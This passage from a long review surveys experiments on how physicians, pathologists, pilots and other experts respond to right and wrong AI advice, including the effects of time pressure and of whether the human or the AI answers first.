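Specialists did better with a disease they treat regularly. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians an AI's advice on six difficult decisions about supporting circulation in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice was often poor. Physicians who received it as simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it.

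The physicians clearly did not just copy the advice. But the 31.8% is the figure for a hypothetical physician who copies all of it, so it does not show what these physicians would have done alone. If they would have chosen the best treatment 70% of the time without advice, the advice would still have harmed their decisions.

The most reassuring evidence comes from lung pathology, where specialists examine tissue for cancer. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PulmoFoundation, a non-conversational model that reads images. Four senior and four junior pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model, at least four weeks apart, producing 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones gained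 4.4.

Pathologists who had been right alone adopted a wrong answer from the model in only 12 of the 5,264 pairs (0.2%). But the model was wrong only 120 times, so they had few opportunities to be misled by it. Their final diagnosis matched the model's wrong answer in 93 of those 120 cases, and in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the model.

The pathologists' larger problem was rejecting good advice. They made about 437 wrong diagnoses when they had the model, and the model had been right in roughly 340 of those cases.

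### Why the harm rates differ so much

The studies of dermatology, ear infections and lung pathology report enough data to separate how often the model was wrong from how people responded to its errors. In the table below, the fourth row is the product of the first three. The lung figures are limits because the published results do not report how many of the 26 pathologists' diagnoses that were right despite a wrong model had also been right without it.

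| | Dermatology | Ear infections | Lung pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, as a share of all decisions | 12.5% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| Professional right alone, as a share of those | 52% | 41% | At most 33% |
| Right answer given up, as a share of those | 35% | 54% | At least 31% |
| Right answers lost to wrong advice, as a share of all decisions | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Participants in the ear study lost right answers to wrong advice about 14 times as often as the lung pathologists. But the pathologists still gave up at least 31% of the right answers that the model contradicted, not far below the rate in dermatology. Most of the difference in harm arose because the pathologists' model was rarely wrong and tended to be wrong on cases that they also misjudged. The 0.2% is therefore evidence that this model was safe to use on these cases, but only weak evidence that pathologists are good at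 catching errors.

Ordinary inconsistency between two readings a month apart is unlikely to explain the pathologists' 12 reversals, because they changed fewer than 1% of their right answers to wrong ones when the model agreed with them.

Experiments that plant many errors may exaggerate the harm per decision, but they may also exaggerate how alert professionals would be in ordinary work. Someone who meets three wrong recommendations in six cases has more reason to become suspicious than someone who meets one in fifty. A purchaser estimating harm should combine the resistance rate from an experiment (how often professionals reject wrong recommendations) with the error rate from real use, and allow for the chance that resistance is lower when errors are rare.

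Professionals also seem to resist wrong advice better when they have independent grounds for disagreeing. The sepsis specialists could draw on the patient's condition and their own years of treating the disease. Physicians faced with an invented disease had no such knowledge, and those looking at a photograph of a deformed eardrum could not test whether it moved, which is one of the main ways to detect fluid behind it. But access to evidence is not enough, since the pilots had working instruments and still shut down a healthy engine.

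In patients with chest pain, experience will probably help a physician notice when an AI assistant mistakes an obvious heart attack for indigestion, but it will help much less when the assistant mistakes a torn aorta for a heart attack.

### How often assistants err in ordinary use

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* measured how often clinicians in African primary care encountered real errors from an AI assistant, which experiments with planted errors cannot show. Evaluators judged that 115 of the assistant's responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations, and considered 37 of these major safety concerns and 78 minor. Clinicians appeared to follow the advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48.

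Clinicians therefore acted at least partly on harmful advice in 58% of the cases where it appeared, or in about one of every 22 responses overall. Some might have made the same choice without the assistant, so it may have caused fewer errors than this. The rate is still far higher than a purchaser would expect from the lung pathology trial. Although 99% of the assistant's responses agreed with local guidelines, a response can follow the guidelines in most respects and still contain a dangerous recommendation.

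Error rates can also vary sharply within one system. PulmoFoundation was wrong in 2.3% of the readings in the pathologists' trial. In a separate study of consecutive patients, it predicted from the main tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and it wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. Sivaraman and colleagues compared their sepsis system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. A supplier's average can therefore hide a high error rate among the patients for whom a hospital most needs an expert's own judgement.

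### What more accurate models change

Most of the language models in these experiments are now old. This matters less than it seems for testing whether people catch errors, because researchers planted the errors and would have to do the same with a newer model. A better model mainly changes how often physicians encounter errors in practice.

That change can outweigh a large loss of vigilance. Suppose a physician would get 1,000 cases right on her own, and an assistant gives wrong advice in 100 of them. If she resists 65% of the wrong advice, as in the dermatology study, she gets 35 cases wrong. If a newer assistant is wrong in only 20 cases and she accepts everything it says, she gets 20 wrong. She is better off with the newer assistant as long as it errs in fewer than 35 of the 1,000 cases.

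This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A newer model may stop making the crude errors that physicians catch easily but keep making the subtle ones, so the number of errors would fall faster than the harm they cause. The calculation also assumes that the physician can work as well as before when the assistant is unavailable.

Evidence from colonoscopies gives some reason to doubt this. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which AI that flagged suspicious tissue raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a different study, the share in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely. That study compared the periods before and after AI was introduced and did not assign doctors at random, so something else, such as a change in patients, may explain part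 of the fall. Sánchez classes such findings as signals that better studies need to confirm.

The harm from less practice does not always outweigh AI's benefit to patients. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez also describes, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so the extra detections did not come with more missed cancers. However, breast screening is a narrow, repetitive task, and the trial did not test how well radiologists read mammograms without AI afterwards.

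Staff may also fail to notice when a system performs badly from the start or gets worse. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system in routine hospital use whose poor performance nobody had noticed. When outside researchers tested it, it scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Experts get the least practice at catching the rarest errors. If an emergency physician sees an acute aortic syndrome about once every three years, and the assistant mislabels one in five of them, the physician would meet that error about once every 15 years. Few physicians could learn to recognise it from ordinary shifts, and it would become even rarer as the assistant improved.

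## Judging what time pressure adds

Most physicians in the experiments described so far had minutes for each case. Qazi and colleagues gave their AI-trained physicians 75 minutes for six cases. A physician with a chest-pain patient may have to decide while a nurse prepares the drug, and researchers often expect such pressure to make people rely more on a machine. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment with time limits of 15 and 4 seconds, whose designers hypothesised this effect.

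People who are short of time make more mistakes even without AI. So if hurried physicians do badly when an assistant gives them wrong advice, this doesn't show that hurry made them accept it. To separate the two effects, researchers have to set the same task with and without a time limit, and with and without AI. If the time limit reduces accuracy as much without AI as with it, it has made people worse at the task but has not changed how they respond to advice.

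### Two routes to the same wrong answer

A deadline could lead someone to follow wrong advice even if she trusts the machine no more than before. A model from Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, helps to show how. It describes a person choosing between two answers who combines the evidence in the case (*E*), the machine's answer (*M*) and what she believed beforehand (*P*). Each is a ratio that favours one answer or the other, and each has an exponent for the weight she gives it:

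odds = *E*^α × *M*^β × *P*^γ

A perfectly rational person would set all three exponents to 1. Rastogi and colleagues represent anchoring on the AI as a β above 1.

Suppose the emergency physician starts undecided between a heart attack and a torn aorta, so *P* is 1. Her findings favour a tear by 8 to 1, and the assistant's "probable heart attack" favours a heart attack by 4 to 1. With proper weights, the odds of a tear are 8/4, or 2 to 1, and she orders a scan. If haste halves the weight she gives her findings (α = 0.5), they count for √8, or about 2.8. The odds of a tear fall to 2.8/4, or 0.7, and she treats her patient for a heart attack. She gave the assistant's answer the same weight both times but took in less about the patient, though an observer would see only that she followed wrong advice.

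The model treats the findings and the assistant's answer as separate evidence, so even a β of 1 is too high when the assistant has only summarised those findings.

### Puzzles with a 30-second limit

The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compares people's use of a chatbot with and without a deadline. It uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that the answer replaces both intuition and deliberate thought. Using a calculator for one step does not count as surrender, because the person is still working out the answer.

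The experiments used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles tend to suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong.

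The second experiment added a time limit. Of the 485 lay participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. Everyone also answered one puzzle without the chatbot. In the table, frequent users are participants who consulted the chatbot on at least two puzzles, and rare users are those who consulted it on one or none.

| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
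| Right answers, rare users | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| Right answers, frequent users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Right answers, frequent users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Followed right advice after consulting the chatbot | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting the chatbot | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate, by a similar amount with or without AI, but it did not make them follow wrong advice more often. It multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 0.55 on the puzzle without the chatbot, and by about 0.54 among frequent users who received wrong advice. Someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one, and the limit left less time for that. Some participants also ran out of time, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

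Subtracting the resistance rate from one doesn't give the share of participants who followed wrong advice, because they gave no answer of their own before seeing the chatbot's. People without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some participants who seemed to follow its wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone.

These figures do not transfer directly to experts. Quick intuition tends to give the wrong answer to the puzzles, whereas an experienced physician's first impression is usually right. But participants could check an answer with a few seconds of arithmetic, while a physician may need 90 seconds to measure blood pressure in both arms. A deadline could therefore reduce her checking more than it reduced theirs.

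In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the payment and feedback raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. People can evidently learn to be more selective, but emergency physicians usually lack prompt feedback.

### Pathologists with and without a limit

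In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison by asking 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates to help them. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and made up for some of the accuracy they lost under the time limit when working alone. It also led to harmful reversals at a rate of about 7%, and the experiment found no increase in that rate under the time limit. But 7% of the 280 timed estimates would be only about 20 reversals, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase.

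The time limit drew the experts' estimates closer to the AI's. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group that probably reports the same experiment, measures reliance from 0 (keeping one's own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's). Average reliance was 0.49 without the limit and 0.55 with it. At those averages, an expert who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would settle on about 50% without the limit and 51% with it. This difference is small, but it grows with the gap between the two estimates. It is consistent with another of the group's findings, that harmful reversals were no more common under the limit but led to larger errors.

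Part of the increase could come from the measure, which counts any change between the two estimates, whatever its direction. Experts who were merely less consistent when hurried could therefore score higher. But a second analysis predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. In that analysis, the AI's estimate also had more weight under the time limit, though still slightly less than the expert's.

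An emergency physician usually chooses between distinct actions, so she can't adjust her decision slightly towards the assistant's answer. A small influence from the assistant would change her decision only if she was already close to switching, and she would then take a different action altogether. Earlier research on other tasks, which Rosbach and colleagues review, is inconsistent. One study found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, and another found that they relied on it less.

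### Trauma staff against the clock

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested decisions much more like the emergency physician's. Their 35 participants, all trained in trauma care, were surgeons, physicians and a nurse practitioner from six US health systems. In each of 12 cases, they decided whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. The researchers excluded one participant's decisions because of faulty videos, which left 816 decisions from the other 34.

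The researchers drew the cases from real emergencies and chose ones in which at least one of the two decisions was borderline. In each video, a voice read out the ambulance report and then the examination findings, while a monitor showed the child's vital signs. This took 73 to 108 seconds, and a countdown clock gave participants another 30 seconds to finish.

Each participant handled three cases without AI. In three others, a display summarised the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also gave two recommendations at the end, one for each decision. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, and they deliberately made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong.

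Participants were more likely to be right with information and recommendations than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21–2.70). Information alone did not significantly improve accuracy (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79–1.98). About 56% of final answers were right without AI, compared with 64–68% when the display included recommendations. Neither kind of display changed how long people took to reach a first or final answer.

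The benefit may not have come mainly from the recommendations. The comparison between information with and without them was inconclusive (1.44, interval 0.96–2.14). Final answers given before the recommendations appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for information alone, even though the two displays were identical up to that point. Unsure participants may have waited for the recommendations, so the early answers may have been on easier decisions. The gap could also be due to chance.

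Participants rarely changed their minds in response to a recommendation. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with one, they had moved on to the next case before it appeared. They saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions. In 31 of those, they had already chosen the right answer, and they switched to the wrong one only twice, a resistance rate of 94% (confidence interval roughly 79% to 99%).

The trauma staff rejected good advice almost as often as bad advice. When a correct recommendation contradicted their wrong answer, they changed it in only 15 of 66 cases, an adoption rate of 23%. Physicians in the dermatology study had resistance and adoption rates of about 65% each. The trauma staff's high resistance rate therefore seems to reflect commitment to a first answer more than skill at telling good advice from bad.

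In about half of all decisions, they also gave a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and vital signs but before the examination findings. They later changed only 11% of their first answers. This is what the recognition-primed decision model predicts for experienced people, but it means many had already chosen an answer when the most specific evidence arrived.

The time limit may have had little to do with this. Participants ran out of time in only eight of the 816 decisions, and they gave most final answers while the voice was still reporting findings. The experiment had no untimed group, so it cannot show whether the time limit made them commit early.

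The study offers some evidence that AI does not speed up framing, since first answers came no earlier with the summary than without it. But the summary appeared only as fast as the voice reported the findings, so it could not give physicians information any sooner. An assistant that had already read the ambulance notes could suggest a frame before the physician had formed one.

The setting also limits what we can conclude about conversational assistants. The cases were videos, so participants could not examine the child or order tests, and they could not ask the display questions. Of the 35 participants, 22 were still in training. The planted errors were in the recommendations, so the experiment did not test the effect of a misleading summary of the findings. One surgical trainee expected the summary to be "pretty objective", and Mastrianni and colleagues warn that people may question a summary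 less than a recommendation. A conversational assistant's account of a case would often look more like the summary.

### Staying with whichever answer came first

Two earlier experiments suggest why the trauma staff were so hard to sway. Rastogi and colleagues showed online workers an AI's prediction at the start of each task, and those with more time were more likely to depart from it when it was wrong. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. Those with more time for the final decision were more likely to accept the suggestion, although people generally kept their first answers.

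More time therefore reduced agreement with the AI in one experiment and increased it in the other. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that in both, time pressure anchored people on whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. The trauma results fit this pattern because most participants had answered before the recommendation appeared. The pathology results also fit, because the experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, so the AI's number was probably the first they had in mind in the second round, and the deadline increased its influence.

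This is still only a pattern across different tasks, and the participants in both earlier experiments were not experts. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, but also with non-experts. If the pattern holds for physicians, a deadline will make them rely more on whichever frame came first, even if it is wrong. That will be the assistant's frame if they read its summary before seeing the patient, and their own if they see the patient first.

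It isn't obvious that giving people more time on every case would help. In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people extra time on the cases where the AI was least confident. People then moved away from its wrong, low-confidence predictions more often, but their overall performance was about the same as under other ways of dividing the time.

### What happens to the frame

Most of these experiments recorded people's answers but not how they understood the problem. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment published in *Strategy Science*, comes closest to testing how a deadline and a chatbot affect that understanding. The 348 participants came from an online research panel, and all had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. They averaged 13 years of experience in their fields.

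Each participant watched pitch videos for two startups that had tried to raise money from the public, one for a water-filter bottle and the other for a charger for power sockets. They listed the pros and cons of each, then chose the startup they expected to do better. In reality the bottle succeeded and the charger failed. The researchers randomly gave some participants a time limit, some a GPT-4o chatbot, some both and some neither. The limit was three minutes for each startup, including the video, and 20 seconds for the final choice.

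The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories, such as costs, market size and value to the customer. Breadth is the number of categories a participant covered for each startup, and depth is the number of points per category.

| | No chatbot, no limit | No chatbot, limit | Chatbot, no limit | Chatbot, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 105 | 85 | 71 |
| Breadth | 4.10 | 3.23 | 9.42 | 4.15 |
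| Depth | 2.39 | 2.43 | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| Felt time pressure (higher means more) | 2.05 | 4.26 | 2.61 | 5.56 |
| Chose the startup that succeeded | 62% | 54% | 66% | 65% |

The chatbot broadened people's accounts of the problem, although an assistant that supplies a frame might be expected to narrow them. It added about 5.3 categories without a time limit but only 0.9 with one, so the deadline removed more than four-fifths of the benefit. Participants with both the limit and the chatbot felt the most time pressure. The limit made people's lists more alike, while the chatbot made them more varied.

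The broader lists may reflect the chatbot's output more than what participants had in mind. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give pros and cons using the same criteria they later counted, so anyone who copied its answer would score high on breadth. Under the time limit, participants with the chatbot remembered an average of 1.44 of the points they had written themselves, compared with 1.99 for participants without it. Those with the chatbot remembered even fewer of its points, an average of 1.20. A physician who could not recall an alternative diagnosis from the assistant's list would not test for it.

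Neither the time limit nor the chatbot significantly changed how often people chose the right startup. But everyone judged the same pair of startups, and the study was too small to rule out useful effects. Under the time limit, 65% of people with the chatbot chose correctly, compared with 54% of those without it, but this difference could be due to chance. The group with both the time limit and the chatbot was the smallest after the researchers excluded people who had not used the chatbot or had not completed the task properly, so some of those who coped worst may be missing.

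The experiment shows that a deadline can narrow the range of considerations a chatbot adds. It does not show whether people under a deadline would notice that a decision was framed wrongly, because it had no planted errors and the chatbot had no information about which startup had succeeded.

### Pilots and emergency call-takers

Two older studies put trained staff under more realistic pressure, though with simpler aids. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. The aid was a "smart icing system", which would sense ice and estimate its effect on the aircraft's performance and controls. Bragg, Basar and colleagues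 (2002) were then helping to develop systems of this type.

With either display, pilots handled the icing better than the unaided group when the information was accurate and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who reads a description still has to choose an action, which gives her a chance to notice that the description does not fit the situation. These results support the concern about wrong advice in fast work, but the pilots were not tested without time pressure, so the effect of the deadline itself is again unknown.

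The other study, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), tested software during real emergency calls in Copenhagen. The software alerted call-takers to a possible cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and resuscitation has to begin at once. It transcribed the call and classified the text, but gave no reasons for its prediction (*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*). A call-taker who doubted an alert could still ask the caller whether the patient was breathing.

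*Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the trial measured how often call-takers recognised a confirmed arrest, how quickly they did so, and how often they guided the caller through resuscitation. These outcomes matter to patients, but they do not show what call-takers asked before accepting or dismissing an alert.

### When a deadline makes advice more valuable

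An assistant can help more under a deadline because the expert makes more errors for it to correct. Suppose a physician is right in 90% of cases when she has time and 80% when she is hurried, while the assistant is right in 90% either way and their errors are independent. Suppose she also adopts 65% of its corrections and keeps 65% of the right answers it contradicts, roughly as in the dermatology study. In 1,000 unhurried cases, she would correct about 59 errors and lose about 32 right answers, for a net gain of 27. In 1,000 hurried cases, she would correct 117 errors and lose 28 right answers, for a net gain of 89. Even if hurry made her give up every right answer the assistant contradicted, she would lose 80 and still have a net gain of 37.

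But emergencies can also make the assistant less accurate, because staff have written fewer notes and test results have not come back. If the assistant were right in only 70% of the hurried cases, she would correct 91 errors and lose 84 right answers, a net gain of only 7. If her resistance rate also fell from 65% to 55%, the result would be a net loss of 17. A deadline's effect on resistance therefore matters most when the assistant has little information to work from.

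### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table lists the participants, deadline and type of aid in each of the main timed studies.

| Study | Participants | Deadline | Compared with no limit? | Aid | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Trauma staff, many in training | Countdown in video cases | No | Display with recommendations | Answers, and when people gave or changed them |
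| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Limit on half the images | Yes | Numerical estimate | Errors, and movement towards the AI's estimate |
| Shaw and Nave | Lay people | 30 seconds per puzzle | Yes | Chatbot | Chatbot use and answers |
| *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* | People with experience of business strategy | Three minutes per startup | Yes | Chatbot | Pros and cons listed, recall and final choice |
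| Sarter and Schroeder | Pilots | Simulated approaches | No | Cockpit display | Handling of icing |
| Blomberg and colleagues | Emergency call-takers | Real calls | No | Alert | Recognition of cardiac arrest and response |

None of these six studies gave a conversational assistant to experts doing urgent work in their own field. The two studies with chatbots used puzzles and startup pitches, and the physicians who used language models in the trials described earlier had no comparable deadline. No fire commanders, military staff or security analysts took part in any of the six, and the pilots used an aid designed more than two decades ago.

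The studies also provide little evidence about checks. Mastrianni and colleagues came closest by recording when people committed to an answer and whether they later changed it, but participants could only watch and answer. Hospitals still have no direct evidence on whether a physician with a deadline and a conversational assistant is less likely to ask how the pain began or to measure blood pressure in the second arm. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the deadline and access to the assistant, and record the physician's checks as well as her answers.

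## Choosing when the assistant speaks and in what form

People under a deadline seem to stay closer to the first answer they encounter. The deadline is fixed, but whoever sets up an assistant decides whether a physician reads "probable heart attack" before she sees her patient, after she enters her own working diagnosis, or only if she asks. They also decide what she reads, such as a drug and dose, or the findings without a diagnosis.

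### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the first two arrangements with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. Both groups used GPT-4 with a long set of instructions. The AI-first group pasted in the case and read the AI's diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. The doctor-first group wrote their answers using ordinary references, then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised what they had written.

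Physicians averaged 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with ordinary references alone. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 in favour of the AI going first. The trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points, so it doesn't show that the order makes no difference. On the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (interval 1.1 to 16).

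The AI alone averaged about 87%, well above the physicians with ordinary references, so any arrangement that draws physicians towards its answers will tend to raise their average. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. The doctor-first group provides some, because its members answered twice. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps, out of four points per case, rose in 52 of 146 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. Some of this change may come from the second look alone, since no group reconsidered its answers without the AI.

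The AI was also less useful as an independent opinion when it went second. It repeated the clinician's diagnoses more often, and it listed all of the clinician's proposed next steps in 52% of the sampled cases, compared with 24% when it went first. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the clinician's input, but this did not reliably work. A safer design would withhold the clinician's answer from the model until the model has written its own analysis, then compare the two. The software can do this itself, so the clinician doesn't have to remember to leave out her guess.

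The doctor-first group took an average of 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. For a patient with a torn aorta, whose risk of death rises by 1–2 percentage points an hour, a 92-second delay adds at most about 0.05 points. But a physician who spent an extra 92 seconds on each of 40 patients in a shift would lose about an hour. Workload is therefore a better argument for letting the AI go first than the risk to the patient from delay, unless the physician has to act within seconds.

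### What changes when people have to hurry

Everett's physicians had about ten minutes per case. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues tested both orders with and without time pressure, though with lay people. In their main experiment, 316 online participants used written rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Half the participants saw two countdown clocks, one for the session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

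| | No AI | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no time pressure | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Score, time pressure | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle, no time pressure | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle, time pressure | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best, no time pressure | – | 41% | 36% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best, time pressure | – | 59% | 44% |

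Without the clocks, it made little difference whether people saw the AI's answer first or second. With the clocks, people who saw it first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle and scored about as well, but they followed the AI's poor advice much more often. At these speeds, someone who saw the AI's answer first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn 22 points, compared with 22 puzzles and 17 points for someone who saw it second. The higher total is a good reason to show the AI's answer first when people face a long queue of minor decisions.

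An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, did not find a clear rise in reliance on the AI under time pressure. People who had worked under a time limit kept working fast after it was removed. If emergency department staff do the same, they will carry habits from a busy evening into a quiet one.

Participants also differed consistently in how readily they followed poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who followed it most scored 70% when they answered before seeing the AI's advice and 55% when they saw the advice first. The others did well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that one setting may not suit everyone in a department.

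### Whether a first judgement survives the AI's answer

Asking the expert to answer first protects her judgement only until the AI's answer appears. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had lay people read witness statements about fictional defendants and rate how likely each one was to be guilty. A supposed AI also gave an assessment, which contradicted the witnesses in one case out of three. Some participants gave their rating before seeing the AI's assessment, and others gave it afterwards.

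In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged the misleading case before seeing the AI's assessment got it right (66%), compared with 28 of the 76 who had already seen the assessment (37%). But when the first group then had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, only 32 of them (43%) still gave the right answer. In the other group, 26 (34%) had given the right answer at that step, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave the same result, with about 30% of each group getting all three misleading cases right while seeing the AI's assessment.

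Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up with the AI's wrong answer, while 32 chose the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. The AI had made those 32 unsure. For the emergency physician, uncertainty can be useful if it leads her to order a scan, but harmful if she had correctly suspected a tear and now waits.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should judge first, the AI should warn of possible errors, and a third party should settle disagreements. This procedure takes more people and time than most emergencies allow. A simpler step is to keep the expert's first answer on the screen next to the AI's, so that she at least sees when she is changing her mind.

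Making experts answer first can also lead them to reject good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that people can be less likely to accept a recommendation, right or wrong, if it is delayed or if they must make a provisional decision first. Whether the expert or the assistant should answer first therefore depends on how much more harm a wrong action would do than a missed correction.

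Suppose that in 1,000 cases the AI could correct 50 of the physician's errors and could mislead her in 20 cases she would have got right. Suppose also that seeing its answer first makes her 15 percentage points more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. On average, she would then correct 7.5 more errors and make 3 more new ones. Showing the AI's answer first is better unless the average new error does more than 2.5 times as much harm as the average correction does good. That ratio might be close to one for an unnecessary blood test, but it could be far higher for anti-clotting drugs given to a patient with a torn aorta.

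The order may also matter in court. In a 2026 study, about 75% of mock jurors found a breach of duty when a radiologist had read a scan only once, after an AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Jurors seem to give some credit for an independent reading. However, their verdicts don't show whether the extra reading finds more disease, and if a hospital adds it only for legal protection, radiologists may not do it carefully.

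### How an early suggestion drew pilots towards a poor route

An experiment with airline pilots shows in more detail how a suggestion changes checking. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around storms. Ten could only sketch routes, and the computer calculated the fuel and time for each route. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route within their limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and automatically received a suggested route at the start.

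In the hardest case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe storms that might have merged. One pilot in the sketching group chose that route, compared with three who could request suggestions and four who received one automatically. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' account of the same study for NASA, says that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". But with ten pilots per group, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more pilots between those two groups about 30% of the time.

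The pilots' reasoning is better evidence than the count, because they thought aloud as they worked. Nine of the ten who received the suggestion automatically worked out routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the group that could request suggestions. But several of the nine drew a western route, rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end, and returned to the computer's route without examining it as hard. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Counting the alternatives these pilots considered would therefore have made their checking look better than it was.

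In an easier case, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer flew the one it suggested, but only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose it. Most of the other eight stayed further from the storm. To draw each leg, the sketching pilots had to zoom in where the route passed close to the bad weather, which led them to question the forecast. Pilots with a finished route mostly skipped this check because they looked at the national map, where the line cleared the storm. All of these routes were acceptable, so skipping the check did no harm in this case.

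The computer's suggestions also prevented mistakes. In another case, four of the ten pilots in the sketching group took a southern route into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three in that group had not looked at the winds. All but one of the other 20 pilots took the better northern route. Layton and colleagues accept that people need help searching many possible routes, and warn that pilots working alone can waste time and attention when time is short.

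The emergency physician has far fewer actions to consider than the pilots did. She needs little help thinking of the standard drugs for a heart attack, so she gains less from an early plan than they did. An early list of causes could still help her if she has forgotten one.

### Leaving it to the expert to ask

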